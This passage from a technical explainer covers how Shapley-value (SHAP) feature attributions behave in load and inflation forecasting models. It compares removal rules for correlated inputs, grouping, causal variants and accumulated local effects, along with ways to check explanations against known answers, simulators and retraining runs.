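| Temperature | 80 | 36.7 |
| Copy of temperature | | 36.7 |

Under the conditional rule, the copy changes none of the expected forecasts, because either temperature column gives the same information as both. But with three features, at least one temperature column comes before yesterday's load in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Yesterday's load therefore gets more of the credit for the interaction, and the total for temperature falls from 80 to about 73 MW. Duplicating a column, which is easy to do by accident when joining weather tables, can thus change the explanation without changing the forecast.

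Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are not a general solution for measuring feature importance. They say that data scientists usually want answers to specific questions, such as whether the data pipeline made an error or whether accuracy would improve without a feature, which Shapley values don't answer directly. Their arguments are mostly mathematical, so they show that the distortions are possible but not how large they are in a typical load model. The error diagnoses in the hospital study show that attributions can still lead to the right answer if someone follows them up with other evidence.

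Chen and colleagues reply in the 2022 survey that having two kinds of Shapley value is not a defect unique to the method. A linear regression with correlated inputs also has many sets of coefficients that fit equally well, so any measure of importance needs a rule for dividing credit among the inputs.

### Near-copies in a forecasting test

*TempShap* measures these effects in forecasting models by splitting the squared error at every horizon among all pairs of feature and lag. Its standard removal rule replaces an unknown value with that feature's training average, which approximates the marginal rule.

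One experiment used synthetic data with two nearly identical features, both noisy versions of the hidden signal that drove the target, and six features of pure noise. The joint value of the pair is the rise in error when both are removed. The table shows how much of that value each method attributed to the pair, averaged over ten runs.

| Correlation between the copies | Shapley | Removing one at a time |
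|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied so much between runs that the two methods were indistinguishable. At 0.98, simple arithmetic predicts the 50%. Suppose the model relies equally on the two copies, and losing one shifts the forecast by 1 unit. Losing both shifts it by 2 units, which adds 4 to the squared error. Losing just one adds 1, so removing them one at a time credits the pair with 1 + 1 = 2, or half. In the Shapley calculation, whichever copy is added first cuts the error from 4 to 1 and the other cuts it from 1 to 0, so the pair is credited with all 4.

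The result depends heavily on what counts as an input. When the researchers removed each feature's whole history, an exact Shapley calculation assigned the pair 347% of its joint value. They suggest that removing one copy's entire history while keeping the other's produces inputs very far from anything in the training data.

*TempShap* also tested whether the rankings are useful, with a deletion test. It removed inputs in order of importance, a tenth of them at a time, and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. A ranking that finds the important inputs should make accuracy fall early. The test covered local climate, transformer oil temperature and exchange rates, with three types of model on each and three training runs of each model, for a total of 27 runs. The researchers then repeated it with a conditional rule, replacing the deleted values with the ones to expect given those that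 remained:

| Replacement for deleted values | Shapley ranking beat removing one at a time | Shapley ranking beat small perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 26 of 27 runs | 24 of 27 runs |
| Conditional average | 11 of 27 runs | 3 of 27 runs |

The Shapley ranking lost its advantage when the test replaced deleted inputs with conditional averages instead of training averages, and it did clearly worse than the method that perturbs inputs slightly. The conditional averages came from a fitted normal distribution that reconstructed some of the oil-temperature data badly, but leaving that dataset out didn't restore the advantage. The Shapley ranking had been computed with training averages as substitutes, so the first test favored it by replacing inputs the same way. Deletion tests are a common way to show that one explanation method is better than another, and this result suggests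 that the outcome can depend on how the test replaces the deleted inputs.

A coarser measure, the average lag at which the most important feature acted, was more stable. Switching to a conditional rule moved it by about one step or less in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model. In the ninth, a neural network forecasting exchange rates, it moved by three steps out of 24. So a forecaster can trust the rough position of the important lags more than the exact credit given to any one of them.

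## What can be done about correlated inputs?

Correlated inputs cause two separate problems. The removal rule may involve running the model on days that can't happen, and there is no single correct way to divide credit for information that two inputs share. Better substitutes for the missing values fix the first problem. The second needs either extra knowledge, such as which input drives which, or a question that doesn't involve dividing the credit.

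### Scoring correlated inputs together

The simplest way to avoid the split is to treat a group of inputs, such as both thermometers or all the load lags, as a single feature. The Shapley calculation then hides or reveals the whole group at once, so it never pairs a 36°C city reading with a January reading from the airport.

In the previous section, an analyst with a 5 MW cut-off could have dropped both thermometers from a load model. As a group, the thermometers have a mean absolute SHAP value of 8.0 MW in the model that uses only the city temperature and 7.8 MW in the model that uses both. The value for wind speed is 6.4 MW in each model, so temperature now ranks first in both. The marginal and conditional rules also agree, because wind is independent of temperature in this example.

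Grouping also cuts the work. The Zurich model's 72 features form three natural groups (past consumption, hour and weekday), which have only eight subsets.

Adding up SHAP values afterwards can give a different total from grouping the inputs beforehand. When the earlier load example gained a duplicate temperature column, the two copies got 36.7 MW each under the conditional rule, or 73 MW together. Grouping the copies from the start gives them the original 80 MW. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* treats four stretches of past values as separate groups and adds up their SHAP values afterwards. Owen values, a variant of Shapley values, avoid the discrepancy by calculating the group's total first and then dividing it among the members, which here gives each copy 40 MW.

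Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, used groups to find which parts of a large dataset improve a forecast. Their data are the individual price quotes behind UK consumer price inflation. For each of 11 spending categories, they computed the share of prices that stayed the same, the mean price change and the deciles of the changes, which makes 121 columns before adding lags. An XGBoost model used these to forecast inflation one to 24 months ahead. An algorithm averaged this "micro" forecast with one based on macroeconomic data and one based on past inflation alone, giving more weight to those that had recently been more accurate.

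The researchers sorted the micro inputs into five groups and evaluated all 32 combinations. The value of a combination was the percentage by which the average error fell when they added a micro forecast trained on only those groups to the other two forecasts. They retrained the model for each combination but reused the settings chosen for the full model, so this took about 1.3 times as much computation as training the full model once. These are the Shapley values, averaged over the 24 horizons. Positive numbers mean lower error.

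| Group | 2015–2019 (%) | 2020–2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices that did not change | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| Mean and middle three deciles of price changes | −0.78 | +0.68 |
| Top three deciles | −0.20 | +0.77 |
| Bottom three deciles | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| Month indicators | +0.24 | +1.04 |
| Total | −0.40 | +2.91 |

After 2020, the size of price changes improved the forecasts, but the share of unchanged prices didn't. The month indicators contributed most. Both rival forecasts already allow for the seasons, so the gain probably comes from combining the month with the price statistics. These results are averages across horizons, and the effects varied. The bottom three deciles helped most at 11 to 14 months ahead and made forecasts worse beyond about 16. The second column covers only 60 months, so I wouldn't rank the groups on differences as small as 0.53 against 0.77.

 

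This study needed no rule for removing inputs because the model was retrained for every combination. *Deep-π* (2026), which uses a neural network to estimate the trend in US inflation, instead evaluates all 512 combinations of nine groups of indicators without retraining, setting the absent groups to their medians. This is exact and quick, but a month with one group at its 2021 level and everything else at its median may be unlike any month on record.

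Grouping inputs can't show which member of a group matters, and it doesn't help when the groups are correlated with each other. Yesterday's load reflects yesterday's weather, so the "lags" and "weather" groups still share credit. Near-copies have to go in the same group, or the split of credit between them stays arbitrary.

### Modelling the missing inputs

An analyst who needs a separate amount for each input can estimate the conditional rule properly. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free R package, with a Python version, that offers about ten ways to do this. Some draw plausible substitutes for the missing inputs, for example by favouring past rows that resemble the forecast row or by fitting a joint normal distribution. Others instead train a second model for each subset S to predict the forecaster's output from the features in S alone. The prediction that minimizes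 expected squared error is the conditional expectation, which is the v(S) the rule requires.

Either way, a poor model of the inputs distorts the attributions. For example, an analyst might explain the load model f = 10x₁, which uses only the city temperature, on the day when both thermometers read two standard deviations above average. The true correlation between the thermometers is 0.9, but training data from a faulty sensor could lead the analyst to estimate 0.5.

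| Assumed correlation | City (MW) | Airport (MW) | MSEᵥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the marginal rule) | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 11 | 9 | 9.5 |

The last column is MSEᵥ, a score that shapr reports for comparing methods. It is the average squared difference between the model's full forecast and the estimated v(S), taken over many forecasts and subsets. The correct conditional expectation gives the lowest possible score, so an analyst can try several methods and keep the one with the lowest score. That minimum is unknown for real data (here it is 9.5, not zero), so MSEᵥ can be used to rank methods but not to tell whether the best one is good enough. It also can't be used to choose between the conditional and marginal removal rules, because it measures closeness to the conditional rule and the marginal rule will score worse by design.

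Olsen and Christensen (2026) compared these methods on real data in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. On seven measurements of shellfish with an average correlation of 0.89, a method that ignores the dependence scored 8.68, while the best method, which used TabPFN, scored 1.14 (lower is better). TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on over 100 million synthetic tables, and it makes predictions for a new table without further training. With an eighth feature added, TabPFN took about four minutes and the previous best method took 12 hours, though on different hardware.

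TabPFN did much worse at explaining a random forest trained on wine data. It scored 0.13 to 0.15, about the same as ignoring the dependence, while a random forest regression scored 0.07. The researchers advise estimating v(S) with a model similar to the one being explained, so tree-based regressions are a sensible first choice for a boosted-tree load model.

The computation still doubles with each added feature. With 14 features, TabPFN took three days and a slower method took 35. To reduce the computation, shapr can also explain groups of features instead of individual ones. Its forecasting function handles several horizons at once and can group the lags. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), shapr and similar packages don't provide confidence intervals with proven coverage for their conditional importances. The paper develops such intervals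 for a conditional version of SAGE.

### Keeping only plausible rows

Another approach keeps the marginal rule's random draws but throws away the absurd ones. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call theirs ManifoldShap:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr]$$

Here Z is the region of plausible rows, which a classifier can learn from the data. The missing values come from the marginal rule. If the city is at 36°C, the method discards an airport reading of 4°C and keeps one of 34°C. This prevents anyone from disguising a biased model by changing its behaviour on impossible rows.

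The method only partly avoids crediting unused inputs. For example, the model f = 10x₁ doesn't use the airport reading. If a row counts as plausible when the two readings are within one standard deviation of each other, the airport still gets about 7.5 MW of the 20 MW. It gets 4 MW if the limit is two standard deviations, and nothing if there is no limit. The credit therefore depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and forecasting data rarely have an obvious place for it.

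Engineered features allow a cleaner solution because the analyst knows their formulas. *RelShap* (2026) uses only combinations of feature values that satisfy these formulas. For example, when the calculation sets temperature to its actual value, it can recompute the degree days from it instead of drawing them at random. In a linear model with two features, this moves half of the derived feature's amount to the feature that determines it. If degree days had 60 MW under the marginal rule, they would keep 30 MW and temperature would gain 30 MW. The method needs no statistical model of the inputs, but it doesn't help with inputs that are merely correlated, such as the two thermometers.

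### Training the forecaster to cope with gaps

All these methods work around a model that needs a complete row. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2026), trained one that doesn't. Their model, SHAPformer, forecasts a week of hourly values from the previous week plus calendar and weather inputs. It is a Transformer, a neural network that combines pieces of input using attention weights:

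$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The score aᵢ measures how relevant piece i is, and αᵢ is its share of the total. Setting aᵢ to −∞ makes αᵢ exactly zero, so nothing from that piece reaches the rest of the network. This technique, called attention manipulation, computes v(S) by running the network with everything outside S masked, so it needs no substitute values.

A network trained only on complete inputs might behave arbitrarily when some are missing, so the researchers masked each past day and each outside input with 50% probability in every training example. For the real data, they used 13 groups, seven for the past days and six for the other inputs, so an exact explanation covers 8,192 subsets of these groups.

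SHAPformer's explanations were tested on synthetic load data with a known formula and two columns of pure noise. Applying SHAP to the formula itself provided the correct importances for comparison. SHAPformer's global importances were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, against 5.4 to 11.1 for three sampling methods applied to an ordinary Transformer. SHAPformer gave the noise columns almost no importance but understated the importance of the month. The test somewhat favours SHAPformer because the correct importances respect dependencies between inputs (if last week's load is known, the calendar stays fixed). The sampling methods mostly ignore these dependencies, so they were partly estimating a different quantity.

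The table gives the seconds needed to explain one forecast.

| Method | Synthetic data | Load | Electricity price |
|---|---|---|---|
| PermutationSHAP, every value separate | 1,124 | 484 | 789 |
| WindowSHAP, same groups as SHAPformer | 7.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| SHAPformer | 21.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The advertised speed-up of 50 to 1,000 times compares the first and last rows. Much of it comes from grouping, since WindowSHAP is already over 130 times as fast as PermutationSHAP. On the real data, SHAPformer is six to eight times as fast as WindowSHAP, and its values are exact. On the synthetic data, it is slower than WindowSHAP because one extra group doubles its work.

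SHAPformer was about as accurate as the ordinary Transformer. On load data from the German grid operator TransnetBW, its error was 266 MW, compared with 263 MW for the Transformer, and on prices it was more accurate. It took 13 times as long to train as the Transformer on the load data and twice as long on the prices.

On the load data, SHAPformer relied most on the past week's load. The ordinary Transformer seemed to rely on the hour and weekday, and much less on past load. Hertel and colleagues conclude that models of similar accuracy can learn different cues. This is plausible, because a model can learn what a normal Tuesday looks like from either the calendar or last week's load. But they explained the two models with different methods, so some of the contrast may come from how those methods remove inputs. Running WindowSHAP on SHAPformer as well would separate the effect of the model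 from the effect of the explanation method.

They also argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data, but its explanations are faithful to how the network behaves when inputs are masked, which isn't how anyone runs it day to day. Suppose the full network ignores the airport thermometer whenever it has the city's reading. The airport still gets credit, because it improves the forecast when the city's reading is masked. Masking also didn't stabilise the importances, which varied by 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points between training runs, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 for the sampling methods.

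Many large pretrained forecasting models accept any set of inputs, so an analyst can withhold a group of inputs without retraining the model, as the calendar study did. How the analyst withholds an input may matter a great deal. When Olsen and Christensen left columns out of TabPFN's table, it scored about 1.1 on the shellfish data. When they kept the columns but marked the values as missing, it scored between 5 and 8, probably because its training data contained few entirely blank columns.

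### When one input drives another

The season affects the temperature, but not the other way around. Asymmetric Shapley values use such knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps every order but changes v(S) to what the forecast would be if someone set the features in S to their values, which would change the features' effects but not their causes.

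Suppose a load model adds 16 MW for each standard deviation that today's temperature falls below its average, and 4 MW for each standard deviation that the seasonal norm falls below its average. The two inputs are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.9. Both are one standard deviation below average, so the forecast is 20 MW above average.

| Method | Season (MW) | Temperature (MW) |
|---|---|---|
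| Marginal | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Conditional | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Causal | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Asymmetric | 18.4 | 1.6 |

The asymmetric values give the season nearly all the credit, because a cold season already implies most of the cold. That suits a planner who wants to know why January is expensive, but not an operator checking a thermometer. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, Jullum and colleagues also found that asymmetric methods gave most credit to the season and almost none to temperature. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports a large shift in a medical simulation, where the share of variation credited to a gene variable rose from 0.11 under the marginal rule to 0.25 under the conditional rule and 0.48 with asymmetric values, while the total stayed at 0.88.

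Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses this framework to argue against the conditional rule. With two features, the conditional values average the results of two causal assumptions, that the season drives the temperature and that the temperature drives the season. In the example, the season gets 18.4 MW under the first assumption and 0.4 MW under the second, for an average of 9.4 MW. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule turns correlation into causation and that analysts should avoid it. This objection is strong if the explanation is supposed to be about causes, but weaker if someone only wants to know what information a reading carries, since a freezing day is evidence of winter.

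Causal methods need a diagram that can't be worked out from the data, and a wrong diagram produces values that look just as plausible. Time order gives a partial diagram for lags, because Monday's load can influence Tuesday's but not the reverse. Asymmetric values based on that order would favour the oldest lags, which doesn't help with choosing lags. Time order also misses shared causes, such as a heatwave that raises the load on both days. In shapr, the analyst has to declare which groups of features share hidden causes like this.

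### Plotting an effect without impossible rows

A partial dependence plot shows how the average forecast changes with one feature. It sets that feature to one value, such as 36°C, in every row of the data, averages the forecasts, and repeats this for other values. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, pointed out that when inputs are correlated, this average includes forecasts for rows far outside the training data, and proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) instead.

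ALE divides the feature's range into intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 with roughly equal numbers of rows. For each interval, the method takes only the rows that fall inside it, runs the model with the feature at the interval's lower and upper edges, and averages the difference:

$$\text{ALE}(z_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,\text{rest}}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\text{rest}})\bigr] - c$$

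Here z₀, z₁, … are the interval edges, n_k is the number of rows in interval k, x_{i,rest} holds row i's other inputs as recorded, and c centres the curve on zero. ALE estimates the effect of going from 30°C to 32°C from hours when the recorded temperature was in that range, so the airport reading is a summer one.

Averaging the forecasts for those hours would also stay within the data, but it would mix in the effect of the airport temperature, which rises at the same time. Taking differences removes that effect. In the model f = 10x₁, the airport's ALE curve is correctly flat, because the model doesn't use that temperature. ALE needs only two model runs per row for each feature.

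ALE draws a curve for the whole dataset and can't break down a single forecast. The curve also depends on how the model happens to divide an effect between nearly identical inputs. The city thermometer's curve has a slope of 10 in one of the two thermometer models and 5 in the other, though their forecasts are nearly the same. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) extends ALE from curves to importance scores.

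### Retraining without the input

Retraining without a feature tests whether the remaining inputs can replace its information. Near-copies can replace each other, so the analyst has to remove them together as well as one at a time.

The inflation study shows that the result of an ablation can depend on the test period. Leaving out the whole micro forecast made almost no difference on average in 2015 to 2019. In 2020 to 2024, including it lowered the combined forecast's error at 19 of the 24 horizons, by up to 9.5%. A forecaster who ran the ablation at the end of 2019 would therefore have had good reason to drop price data that proved useful over the next five years.

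### Matching the method to the task

The load model is again f = 10x₁, on a day when both thermometers read two standard deviations above average. We assume that the model is correct and that other influences on load add random noise of 20 MW. Each row of the table gives the answer to a different question about the two inputs.

| Question | Method | City | Airport | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
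| How far did the reading move today's forecast? | Marginal rule | 20 MW | 0 | 20 MW |
| How much information about the forecast does it carry? | Conditional rule | 11 MW | 9 MW | 20 MW |
| How much would the typical error rise without it? | Retraining | 0.5 MW | 0 | 2.4 MW |

The first row applies when the analyst is looking for a fault in the data pipeline. If the airport sensor failed last night, the forecast didn't change, and only the marginal rule gives that sensor a value of zero. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend the marginal rule for debugging and the conditional rule for predictive importance. To limit the impossible rows that the marginal rule creates, the analyst can draw the reference data from similar days. For example, using January rows as the reference for a January forecast keeps July temperatures out of the calculation.

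The second row suits someone who wants to know what the data contain, such as whether a cheap airport feed tracks the same weather as a city station. If it doesn't matter which thermometer gets the credit, grouping them gives the 20 MW in the last column without a model of how their readings vary together.

The third row is the useful one for deciding which features to drop. The city reading gets all the credit under the marginal rule, but a model retrained on the airport reading alone would have a typical error of 20.5 MW instead of 20 MW. A forecaster paying for both feeds could cancel either one, but cancelling both would raise the error to 22.4 MW.

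## How can you check an explanation before acting on it?

Suppose a breakdown attributes 120 MW of tomorrow's forecast load to rain, and a grid operator decides to buy extra reserve power whenever rain is due. That decision can go wrong for three reasons. The calculation may be inaccurate, with rain really adding only 20 MW to the model's forecast. The model may be wrong about how rain affects demand, perhaps because rain in the training data mostly fell on dark winter afternoons. Or the operator may misread a correct number, taking 120 MW as the amount a storm adds to demand when it is only rain's share of the gap between this forecast and the base value. A check for one of these problems usually misses the other two.

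### Testing the method on a known answer

A forecaster can test SHAP code on a simple formula whose correct explanation is known in advance, unlike that of a large forecasting model. If the formula adds up a separate curve for each feature, then under the marginal rule each feature's SHAP value is its curve at today's value minus the curve's average over the reference data. The forecaster can apply the formula to the real feature table, keeping its correlations, and run the same SHAP code used for the model. If the results don't match the known values, the code is probably using a different removal rule, reference dataset or sample from the one the forecaster intended. SHAPformer's test on synthetic load also relied on a known formula.

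Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a physical system with known equations, the Lorenz-63 model of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x) \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The state (x, y, z) keeps circling one of two lobes and crossing to the other at irregular intervals. It is very sensitive to small changes near the crossing. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999).

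The equations also give the rate at which each output changes with each input, without using the network. The researchers built three reference answers from these rates. The first, for methods that measure sensitivity, is the rates themselves. The second, for methods that measure contributions relative to zero, multiplies each rate by the input's value. The third, for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, averages each rate along a straight line from a baseline state to the current one and multiplies the average by the change in that input. Integrated Gradients sums a network's rates of change along such a line.

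They compared seven methods with all three references at 500 points. The methods fell into three groups, each of which agreed best with the reference built for it. The sizes of the attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. These figures leave out one variant that passes on only positive contributions, which makes it poorly suited to forecasting for the same reason that Grad-CAM struggled with holidays. Two methods can therefore disagree strongly while both are accurate. In a load model, a sensitivity to temperature is in megawatts per degree and a SHAP value is in megawatts, so they need not rank the inputs alike.

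Forecast accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the explanations. Attributions were furthest from their references in the stable lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate, and closest in the unstable corridor between the lobes. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors grow so slowly in the lobes that a network can learn the wrong rates there and still forecast well. This is plausible, but the geometry may also explain some of the difference. In the corridor, one direction of change dominates, so a network that gets that direction right scores well on their measure even if it gets the others wrong.

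The network causes at least part of the mismatch in the lobes. One of the seven methods uses the network's own rates of change, which software can calculate exactly. When those rates differ from the ones the equations give, the network has learned something different from the physics.

### Scoring explanations without a known answer

*Validating Explainer Methods* (Haag, Hopf and Staake, 2026) proposes scoring explanations on real data by calculation, without human judges. The procedure splits the data, trains each model, generates its explanations, and compares the explanation methods on four measures: model fit, consistency, stability and faithfulness. As these terms are usually used, a method is consistent if it gives similar explanations for similar models, stable if it gives similar explanations for similar cases, and faithful if the features it ranks highest are the ones the model depends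 on.

The paper demonstrates the procedure on estimates of electricity demand for energy benchmarking, using four methods. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, explain a model after training. LIME does this by fitting a simple linear model around one case. The other two, linear regression and the Explainable Boosting Machine, need no separate explanation step. A linear regression can be read from its coefficients. An Explainable Boosting Machine adds up one learned curve per feature (plus, in some versions, terms for a few pairs of features), so its breakdown comes straight from the model.

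The approach is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for choosing between methods, but a good score on some of these measures is weak evidence of a good explanation. A method that always credited temperature with the whole forecast would be perfectly consistent and stable. Haag and colleagues include model fit because earlier research suggests that accurate models tend to have better explanations, but the Lorenz results show that this link can fail within a single model. The comparison therefore depends mostly on faithfulness. Faithfulness tests often delete inputs, so the winner can depend on what replaces them, as it did in *TempShap*.

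### Is the model right about the world?

Even a faithful explanation is misleading if the model has learned the wrong thing. The direct test is to change a driver in the real system and see whether the outcome changes as the model predicts. A real flood can't be rerun with more rain, so Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, used a drainage simulator. They trained four kinds of model to forecast water levels in a simulated coastal network. For each of 150 test storms, they made 51 pairs of simulator runs. The runs in each pair shared the same history and differed only in future rainfall, sea level, or gate and pump settings.

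They compared the change in the forecast peak with the change in the simulated one:

$$k = \text{median}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{model}}}{\Delta_{\text{sim}}}\right)$$

A k of 1 means the model responds as strongly as the simulator, and a k of 0 means it doesn't respond. For an extra inch of rain, k ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 across the four models. For a one-foot rise in sea level at the outlet, k was 0.00 for every model, as it was for the gate, the weir and the pump. Shapley values for rain ranked the locations reasonably well, but those for storm surge were nearly as inaccurate as those of a model that doesn't respond to the sea.

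The accuracy scores didn't show any of this. Two of the models had almost the same accuracy when given the actual rainfall (within 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But when the researchers added rain, one forecast a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where the simulated peak rose, and the other did so a tenth as often. The sea-level test was harsh because the rise was larger than nearly all those in the training storms. But planners ask about such cases, and every model's forecasts would have led them to conclude that the sea didn't matter.

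#### What untrained copies revealed

Zheng and colleagues also ran the tests on untrained copies of each model. An attribution that looks much the same before and after training can't be evidence of what the model learned.

For rain in the simulated network, the trained models' attributions had at least twice as high a rank correlation with the simulator's as the untrained copies' did. At real tidal stations in Miami-Dade, however, untrained copies that contained physical equations already gave storm surge attributions comparable to those of the trained models. A plot showing a sensible surge effect there would mostly reflect what the designers built into the model rather than something it learned from the data.

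Sarpong and Commey describe two standard versions of this control. One replaces a network's weights with random values, and the other retrains the model on shuffled outcomes. In both cases the attributions should change a lot. A boosted-tree model has no weights to randomise, so a load forecaster would use the second version and train on shuffled loads. If a feature still ranks near the top, its rank is partly a product of the method. Split-based importance, for example, favours features with many distinct values. Passing these controls is necessary but not sufficient, because a method can respond to training and still be inaccurate.

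#### Why past observations are a weak substitute

No paired runs exist for the real regions, so Zheng and colleagues tried a check based on historical data. They replaced the rainfall forecast with the rainfall that actually fell, recorded how much the model's peak changed, and tested whether that change helped explain the observed water level. Then they tried the same check on the simulated network, where they knew which models were wrong.

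The check failed badly. The researchers had deliberately made some of the test models wrong by feeding them only half of the change in rainfall or sea level, or by reversing its sign. The looser version of the check passed every half-strength model and one of the reversed ones. The stricter version passed the model that often forecast falling peaks under added rain, and rejected two that matched the simulator's rain response more closely. Zheng and colleagues therefore label explanations of individual drivers in the real regions "not checkable", and report alongside them how the same kind of model did in simulation.

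This is an unusually honest way to present an explanation, though the simulated evidence comes from two small synthetic networks and may not apply to Miami. Electricity forecasters rarely have a simulator of demand, but they do have occasional experiments, such as a factory's planned shutdown or a scheme that pays large customers to cut their use at a set hour. A model said to capture the effect of industrial load should forecast demand on those days roughly correctly.

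### Would the explanation survive a rerun?

An explanation can also change when the grid and the weather stay the same. Estimating SHAP values from a different sample of reference rows changes the values for the same model. Retraining with a different random seed, or on slightly different data, gives a different model with about the same accuracy, and its explanations can differ too.

Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) checked the first of these in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*. Their neural networks forecast Texas load one hour ahead from the previous 24 hours of load, weather and calendar data. They redrew the 500 reference rows 20 times and compared the importance rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. The τ was 0.91, so about 95% of pairs kept their order.

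That is good evidence that 500 rows were enough, but not that another training run would give the same ranking. The researchers trained each model with three seeds but report only how accuracy varied. One of their main findings is that wind speed rises from seventh to fourth place during extreme weather. The inputs also include a "feels-like" temperature, which already reflects wind chill, so a model trained with another seed might rely more on that column and less on wind speed. Comparing rankings across the three existing sets of models would have tested this with little extra compute.

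The two checks can give very different results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studied small neural networks that classified tumours from 30 features, which form 435 pairs. A pair counted as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time.

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Reference sample of 200 rows, same network | 4% |
| Reference sample of 50 rows, same network | 11% |
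| The network, retrained 20 times | 87% |

The dataset is small (569 patients) and the task isn't forecasting, so 87% is not a reliable estimate for a load model with years of hourly data. Boosted trees were more stable, with 23% of pairs unstable when only the seed changed. But *Signal or noise?* also found instability in neural networks that classify heart recordings, where attribution maps from networks trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.

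Caraker and colleagues also prove that some instability is unavoidable. If two equally good models rank a pair of near-copies in opposite orders, a ranking that is true to each model has to change between them. A ranking that stays fixed contradicts one of the models, unless it leaves the pair tied. Their remedy is to train many models, average the importances, and report a tie where the data can't separate two features. They test each pair with

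$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where d̄ is the average difference in importance between the two features over M trained models, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. A Z below 1.96 means the order could easily be chance.

A high Z describes the average across models, so a single model can still rank two features in the opposite order. Suppose the importance of the load 24 hours earlier exceeds that of the load 168 hours earlier by 3 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 6 MW between runs. Ten models give Z = 1.6, and 25 models give Z = 2.5, which passes the 1.96 threshold. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, a single model still reverses the order about 31% of the time, however many others the forecaster trains. Caraker and colleagues say that a pair with Z above 1.96 flips at most about 2.5% of the time, but this doesn't follow from their formula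 with 25 models.

The averaged ranking also describes a group of models, so it may not fit the one in use. A forecaster can avoid this mismatch by using the average of the models' forecasts. If all the models are explained with the same reference data and removal rule, averaging their SHAP values gives the SHAP values of the average forecast, so the explanation matches the forecast.

How much an explanation's stability across training seeds matters depends on the decision. Tracing last night's bad forecast requires the breakdown for the model that made it, regardless of what another seed would have produced. But someone about to cancel a weather feed because it ranked tenth in importance should first retrain with other seeds to see whether the ranking holds.

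### What people conclude from it

People can misread even an accurate explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another explanation tool to look for common faults in data and models, and then surveyed 197 more. The participants tended to trust the tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Since these participants build models for a living, a control-room operator reading a waterfall plot during a cold snap is unlikely to do better without training.

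A large attribution shows that the model uses a feature, not that the feature is related to the outcome, and even experts can confuse the two. Say one meter records the combined demand of a town's homes and a pumping station that runs at random times, and a second meter records the pump alone. To estimate the homes' demand, a model should subtract the second reading from the first. If the pump is drawing 50 MW more than usual, its meter gets an attribution of −50 MW. This accurately reflects the model's calculation, and the model is right, but the pump neither affects household demand nor correlates with it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists SHAP, LIME and permutation importance among the methods that assign importance to them.

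There is little evidence from working forecasters. Haag and colleagues cite research in which explanations improved people's decisions, raised their trust, and made them more willing to accept a machine's advice. Greater trust and acceptance help only when the advice is good. Sarpong and Commey note that tests with domain experts on real tasks remain rare, and Abubakkar and colleagues leave a trial in a utility's control room to future work.

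Such a trial can be simple. A utility could plant faults in archived data, such as a stuck thermometer or a missing holiday, and randomly give half its forecasters SHAP plots along with the usual charts. It could then compare how many faults each group found, how long they took, and how often they blamed a correct input, none of which a survey about whether they liked the plots would measure.

### What no attribution can settle

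An attribution can be no better than a random guess at showing what the model would do if an input changed, though many people use it for that purpose. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete is another name for locally accurate (the amounts add up), and linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. The proof also requires the models to come from a moderately flexible class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

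For example, two models forecast load from temperature alone, and the reference data contain equal numbers of hours at 0, 10 and 20°C.

| Temperature (°C) | Model A (MW) | Model B (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 25 | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| 30 (today) | 1,200 | 1,200 |
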